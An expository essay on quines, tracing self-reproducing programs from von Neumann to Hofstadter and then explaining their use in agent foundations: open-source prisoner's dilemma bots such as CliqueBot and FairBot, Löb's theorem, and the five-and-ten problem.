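In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked on automata that could build copies of themselves. Such an automaton occupies a grid of cells and builds a machine by following a stored description of it. It also copies the description without following it, so the new machine has one too. The description has the same two uses as the template in a quine.

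*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes both quines and von Neumann's automaton as direct consequences of Kleene's theorem. For the automaton, f turns a description into the procedure for building the machine described. This is right about the self-reference, but it assumes a machine that can build any other machine from a description. Designing such a machine was a large part of von Neumann's work.

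In the 1960s, Hamish Dewar, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, may have written the first self-reproducing program in an ordinary programming language. He is usually said to have written it in Atlas Autocode. Bratley and Millo, who say Dewar's program encouraged them to look for others, say it was written in IMP, a later Edinburgh language that grew out of Atlas Autocode. Their acknowledgement is the earlier evidence, though Dewar may have written more than one version.

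Bratley and Millo worked at the University of Montreal and published programs in four languages:

- The SNOBOL program punched a deck of cards identical to the deck that contained it.
- The LISP program printed a list with the same structure as itself.
- The FORTRAN program wrote its text to tape, storing it in 64 blocks of ten characters.
- The ALGOL 60 program printed itself as one continuous line, at least on paper, since the authors could not test it on their machine.

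Quotation marks made the ALGOL program difficult to write. ALGOL 60 has different opening and closing marks, and the authors found no way to print a closing mark by itself using their own system's output commands. They wrote the program for a different set of commands, which included one for printing a single symbol.

The LISP program is a borderline case because it gets part of its text by retrieving the stored definition of one of its own functions from the LISP system. This does not break the rule against reading files, but it is close to what the rule was meant to prevent. A stricter rule against a program looking up its own source by any means would probably exclude it.

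Bratley and Millo also gave a general recipe, in which the program stores its printing instructions in a string, prints the string inside quotation marks, and then prints it again without them. They found that something about the problem "excites keen programmers", and that colleagues were working on versions for practically every compiler on the Montreal system.

### Are all quines the same?

If one recipe for writing a quine works in every language, there may be only one quine. Moss (2023) argues mathematically for this idea in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, concluding that all quines are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details".

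Moss starts with a tiny language that has two basic programs. One is the empty program. The other, called d, takes whatever text is in the computer's memory and puts in front of it an instruction to write that text. Programs can be combined by running one after another or by applying one to the text of another. Applying d to d gives a quine. Moss also translates it into English, and a slightly reworded version is:

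> write "put an instruction to write the register's text in front of that text", put an instruction to write the register's text in front of that text

The register is the computer's memory, which starts empty. The first half of the program puts the quoted instruction into the register. The second half then adds, in front of that text, an instruction to write it, so the register's contents become the same as the program.

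In this language, d applied to d is the only quine apart from the empty program. After simplification, any non-empty quine must be d applied to some program u, and running it gives the same result as applying u to itself. If u contains n copies of d, the quine contains n + 1, while u applied to itself contains 2n, and simplifying it never reduces that number. The two can be equal only if n + 1 is at least 2n, so n is at most 1. The only non-empty program with a single d is d itself, so u is d.

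Adding a second instruction, which turns a text into an instruction to write that text, produces no more quines, but it does allow pairs of different programs that print each other. Moss shows that there are exactly two such pairs, one of which Austin Slattery discovered. Slattery also found longer cycles, of any length, in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first.

The uniqueness is a property of these small languages, and Python has infinitely many quines. Adding the same comment to both halves of the one-line program gives another:

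```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c) # hello'; print(c % c) # hello
```

Moss could reasonably call the comment an inessential detail. A more serious limitation is that the proof does not cover quines that insert one string into another, as Moss says the Python quines on the internet do. The program at the start of this section is one of these. The claim about all quines in any language is plausible and fits Bratley and Millo's experience, but the theorem establishes it only for the two small languages.

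The classic LISP quine is much closer to Moss's model. Its first half is this function:

```
(lambda (x) (list x (list (quote quote) x)))
```

The first half of the program is a function that takes any expression x and returns x followed by a quotation of x. The second half is a quotation of that function. Applying the function to its own quotation therefore returns the function followed by its quotation, which is the program itself.

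### ENIUQ and the naming of quines

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* has a program of the same design that defines a procedure called ENIUQ, which prints its input twice, first plain and then in quotation marks and brackets. Given the input DOUBLE-BUBBLE, it prints DOUBLE-BUBBLE ['DOUBLE-BUBBLE']. The name is "quine" spelled backwards, because quining a phrase puts the quotation first and ENIUQ puts it last. The program then applies ENIUQ to a string that contains the definition and the word ENIUQ, and the output is the whole program.

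Hofstadter, however, calls such a program a "self-rep", short for self-reproduction. The chapter is called "Self-Ref and Self-Rep", and two of its sections are "A Self-Rep by Augmentation" and "A Kimian Self-Rep". There he uses "quine" as a verb for something one does to a phrase, and "eniuq", the same word reversed, as the name of a procedure inside the program, not the program itself.

This casts doubt on the common claim that Hofstadter coined the noun "quine" for self-printing programs in 1979. *Word of the Week! Quine* (2024), a post on a University of Richmond blog, quotes a more careful version from Wiktionary, which credits Hofstadter's book with the senses "related to self-reference". That is correct for the verb, but it does not show that the book used the noun for programs.

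In September 1990, eleven years after Hofstadter's book, Timothy Meyer asked a Usenet group on the C language for a "self-printing C program", which he explained was a program that outputs a copy of its own text. The reply, Quitt (1990), *Self-printing C program*, supplied one from the puzzle column of a Unix users' newsletter of winter 1989. The word "quine" appears in neither message. This suggests that a C programmer could not yet count on others knowing the noun, though one exchange cannot show that it did not exist.

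The noun later entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry that Cool Jargon of the Day reproduces derives it from Quine's name "via Douglas Hofstadter", and describes the search for the shortest quine in a given language as a common amusement. "Via" credits Hofstadter with connecting Quine's name to this kind of self-reference, but leaves open who first called a program a quine. Most likely, readers of Hofstadter's book turned the verb into a noun, which was a small step once ENIUQ had put the word, backwards, inside a self-printing program.

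Theorists were slower to adopt the word "quine". Moschovakis still wrote about "self reproducing Turing machines" in 2010, and *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* used the phrase "a self-reproducing program" in 2013. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* used "quine" in 2014, and recommended finding one as "a fun exercise for all students of computer science".

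## Agents that quine their own source code

A program that measures its own length has to rebuild its own text before counting the characters. Theorists of artificial agents call this rebuilding "quining". The usage comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, which attracts many people concerned with AI alignment.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note that the diagonal lemma does for formulas what Kleene's recursion theorem does for programs, and they "informally use 'quining' to refer to both of these techniques". Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, were already using the word in discussions of decision theory by 2010, and one of them treated it as another name for reasoning from symmetry.

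Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, also gives the noun a broader meaning. Its entry defines a quine as a program that "knows" its whole source code "via indirect self-reference, rather than by getting it as input". This includes programs that use their code for something other than printing it.

Many theories of rational choice give an agent no reason to quine its own source code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the agents in such theories "dualistic", because they stand outside their environment and rarely have to reason about themselves. An agent may have a reason to quine its source code if others can read it, since their behaviour may depend on the text.

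### The prisoner's dilemma with open source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's. The payoffs are the traditional ones, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also uses.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
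| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. In the 1980s Binmore proposed a version in which Turing machines exchange Gödel numbers before they play. According to Barasz and colleagues, Binmore still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

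### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. They trace it to papers by McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), and to Tennenholtz (2004), who reproduced the result in research on multi-agent systems. Contributors to LessWrong worked on the same idea before they came across this literature.

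In Python, the program can use the same template trick as the one that measures its length:

```
c='c=%r; me=c%%c; play=lambda other: "C" if other==me else "D"'; me=c%c; play=lambda other: "C" if other==me else "D"
```

The instruction `me=c%c` rebuilds the program's full text. The last instruction defines a function, `play`, that takes the other program's text and returns C for "cooperate" if that text is the same as `me`, and D for "defect" otherwise. The program uses its own text only in the comparison `other==me`.

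Two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

This cooperation is fragile. If one player adds a space before `play` in both halves of their program, the program still follows the same rule, but the two players' texts no longer match, so both programs defect.

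Adding the space only to the unquoted half is worse. The altered program still rebuilds the original text, without the space, so it treats the original as a copy of itself and cooperates. The original finds a difference between the texts and defects, which gives it 5 and the altered program 0. If the altered program meets an exact copy of itself, both defect.

A more tolerant program compares only the beginning of the text. It starts with a fixed block of code that cooperates if the opponent starts with the same block, and otherwise passes control to whatever code comes next. The block runs first, so the later code cannot undo its decision. But everyone still has to agree on the exact text of the block.

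Looser matching is unsafe. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this quite makes sense, and he is right to, because a program can include the string as a comment and defect anyway.

### Löb's theorem

A program could work out what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Two programs that try to do this by running each other's code never finish. They can avoid this problem by searching for proofs about each other instead, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

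Let T be a theory containing Peano arithmetic, which is Robinson arithmetic plus induction. Write □φ for Prov(⌜φ⌝), the arithmetic sentence stating that φ is provable in T, and → for "if ... then". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ states that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this formula only for sentences φ that it already proves, which is surprising because one might expect T to prove it for every sentence. If φ is 0=1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

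The proof uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

In English, ψ is roughly "If this sentence is provable, then φ". The proof also needs three facts about provability. If T proves a sentence, then T proves that the sentence is provable. T proves that whatever follows from provable sentences is provable. And T proves □χ → □□χ for every sentence χ, which is the first fact, stated inside T.

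1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so it also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
4. The sentence in step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give φ.

### Cooperating because of a proof

The agent that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot needs its own source code to state the sentence it tries to prove, because that sentence is about what the opponent does when given FairBot's code. If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

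Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

The proof also works for two FairBots written differently. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, A holds exactly when B is provable, and B holds exactly when A is provable. Peano arithmetic can establish this by examining the programs, and then:

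1. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
2. If B is provable, then A holds. If A is provable, then B holds.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B both hold.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. So A and B both hold.

Extra spaces in the source code no longer matter. Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, use different Gödel numberings, and even search for proofs in different theories, provided those theories share enough arithmetic to carry out the argument.

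The outcome is cooperation because FairBot requires a proof to cooperate rather than to defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies the reverse policy, CupodBot, which cooperates unless there is a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other. The paper's counterpart to FairBot is DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation within a fixed length.

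Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to settle the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program's search into the other's, so if both have the same length limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defected, which is impossible in a system that proves only true statements. So both searches fail, which means DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

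A program that has to stop also needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues proved one in the proof-checking language Lean and used it to prove that two DupocBots cooperate whenever their length limit is large enough. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. About 96,000 of those lines prove that a theory can verify its own proofs without the verification becoming too long, which is a bounded counterpart of the facts about provability used in Löb's proof. The theorem does not give the required limit, and running the search would be impractical.

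FairBot also has a strategic fault. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could safely have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

PrudentBot has to look for this second proof in a stronger theory. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom. When proofs have a limited length, the corresponding question is how long a proof must be to show that no contradiction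 can be derived within that limit. This question is open, and Duclaux and colleagues show that whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself depends on the answer.

Language models offer a less demanding substitute for proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly classified 87.6% of the original programs, and 84.2% when scrambled names replaced all the meaningful ones.

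Such a judgement still works despite changes of wording that would make CliqueBot defect. It lacks FairBot's guarantee, because a program that cooperates based on a mistaken judgement can get a payoff of 0.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs that played ten rounds against each other, and let it rewrite them nine times. The first versions examined their opponents' code the most, and later versions did so much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs moved towards simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation. This makes sense when there are earlier rounds to react to, but it would not help in a single round, the case that CliqueBot and FairBot address.

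### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also search for proofs about its own choice. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Slepnev, describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent is a function, `agent()`, that returns an action, and the world is a function, `world()`, that calls `agent()` and returns the payoff. Since the agent will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. One answer is to look for proofs of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns this action, then `world()` returns that payoff".

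In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if an agent does not take an action, any claim about what follows from taking it is true, however absurd. A proof of such a claim is called spurious when it leads the agent to reject a good action.

Suppose the agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its payoff is the value of the note. A separate program supplies it with a proof. If the proof establishes that one action gives a certain payoff and the other gives no more, the agent takes the first action. Let X be the sentence "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". Let the separate program search for a proof of X and hand over any proof it finds. X and the program refer to each other, which quining makes possible. Then:

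1. Suppose X is provable. The program finds a proof, and the agent takes the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because its condition is false.
3. So if X is provable, X is true. The theory can prove this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. So the agent takes the five.

The proof contains no false statement or invalid step. FairBot cooperates with itself by the same reasoning, but here the reasoning costs the agent five dollars. This happens partly because the proof searcher was looking for X. If it had been looking for the corresponding sentence about the ten, it would have found a short, direct proof. An agent that checks the shortest proofs first would therefore probably do well in this simple world, but in a complicated one the direct proof might be the longer of the two.

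One repair is to finish the search before acting. The agent examines all proofs up to some length, lists every payoff they establish for an action, and takes the action with the highest one. The genuine proof that taking the ten gives 10 is short, so the highest payoff listed is at least 10. If the theory proves only truths, the agent really gets that payoff, because taking the action makes the statement's condition true. A spurious proof that taking the ten gives 0 does no harm, because the agent ignores the lower figure. The guarantee covers only actions whose good results have proofs within the length limit.

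Another repair is called playing chicken with the proof system. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. A theory that proves only truths therefore cannot contain such a proof within the limit of the search. This blocks X, provided the search covers proofs slightly longer than those the agent accepts from outside. From the rules of the world, the theory can prove that the agent gets 10 if it does not take the five. If X had a proof that the agent would accept, the two together would prove that the agent takes the five and leaves the ten. The search would find that proof and the agent would take the ten, so the theory would have proved something false.

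A third proposal is for the agent to act at random with a tiny probability, so that it can never rule out an action completely. Logic alone no longer determines what the agent does, and it has to compare expected payoffs instead of proving what each action leads to.

The chicken rule is the neater of these last two, but it only prevents the agent from learning its decision too early. It doesn't explain what "would" means for an action the agent never takes.

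### Whose text is it?

In the CliqueBot with a space in only one half, the variable `me` does not contain the program's text. Quining reconstructs whatever text the author put into the template and does not compare the result with the running program. Someone could also wrap a CliqueBot in a larger program that runs it unchanged, and it would still rebuild the text without the wrapper.

An agent can also have access to its source code without quining. The LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* grants its agent "access to your own source code", and Duclaux and colleagues give their programs a built-in symbol that stands for the program itself. Neither approach requires writing a template, but a program that receives its text as an ordinary input depends on whoever supplies it. An opponent simulating the program could pass it a different text to see how it responds. To mislead a quining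 program about its text, the opponent would have to alter the program.

Neither method involves the agent knowing that the text is its own. CliqueBot only compares two strings, so it doesn't need to know this and would work the same if its author had called the variable `x`.

The difference matters more for an agent that must decide whether to trust a copy of itself. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, another LessWrong post, considers AI systems that accept a successor only if they can prove it safe. Such a system cannot approve an exact copy of itself by ordinary reasoning, because it would have to infer that whatever its own theory proves safe is safe, and Löb's theorem blocks that inference. The post suggests that "by quining" one could write a system that recognises its own text and approves it, but concedes that this does not help with more interesting kinds of self-modification.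 Recognising its own text does not help the system judge an improved version, just as CliqueBot cannot judge a FairBot.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) treats self-knowledge in a stricter sense. The machine is an idealised reasoner, and to know its own code it must know which program generates everything it knows. Earlier proofs that this is impossible assumed that the machine also knows its own factivity, that is, that whatever it knows is true.

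Löb's theorem suggests why a machine's knowledge of its own code conflicts with knowledge of its own factivity. A machine with both would know, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, that if a particular program generates φ, then φ is true. Since that program generates the machine's own knowledge, by Löb's argument the machine would know every φ, including 0=1. Alexander avoids this by constructing a machine that knows its own code but not its own factivity.
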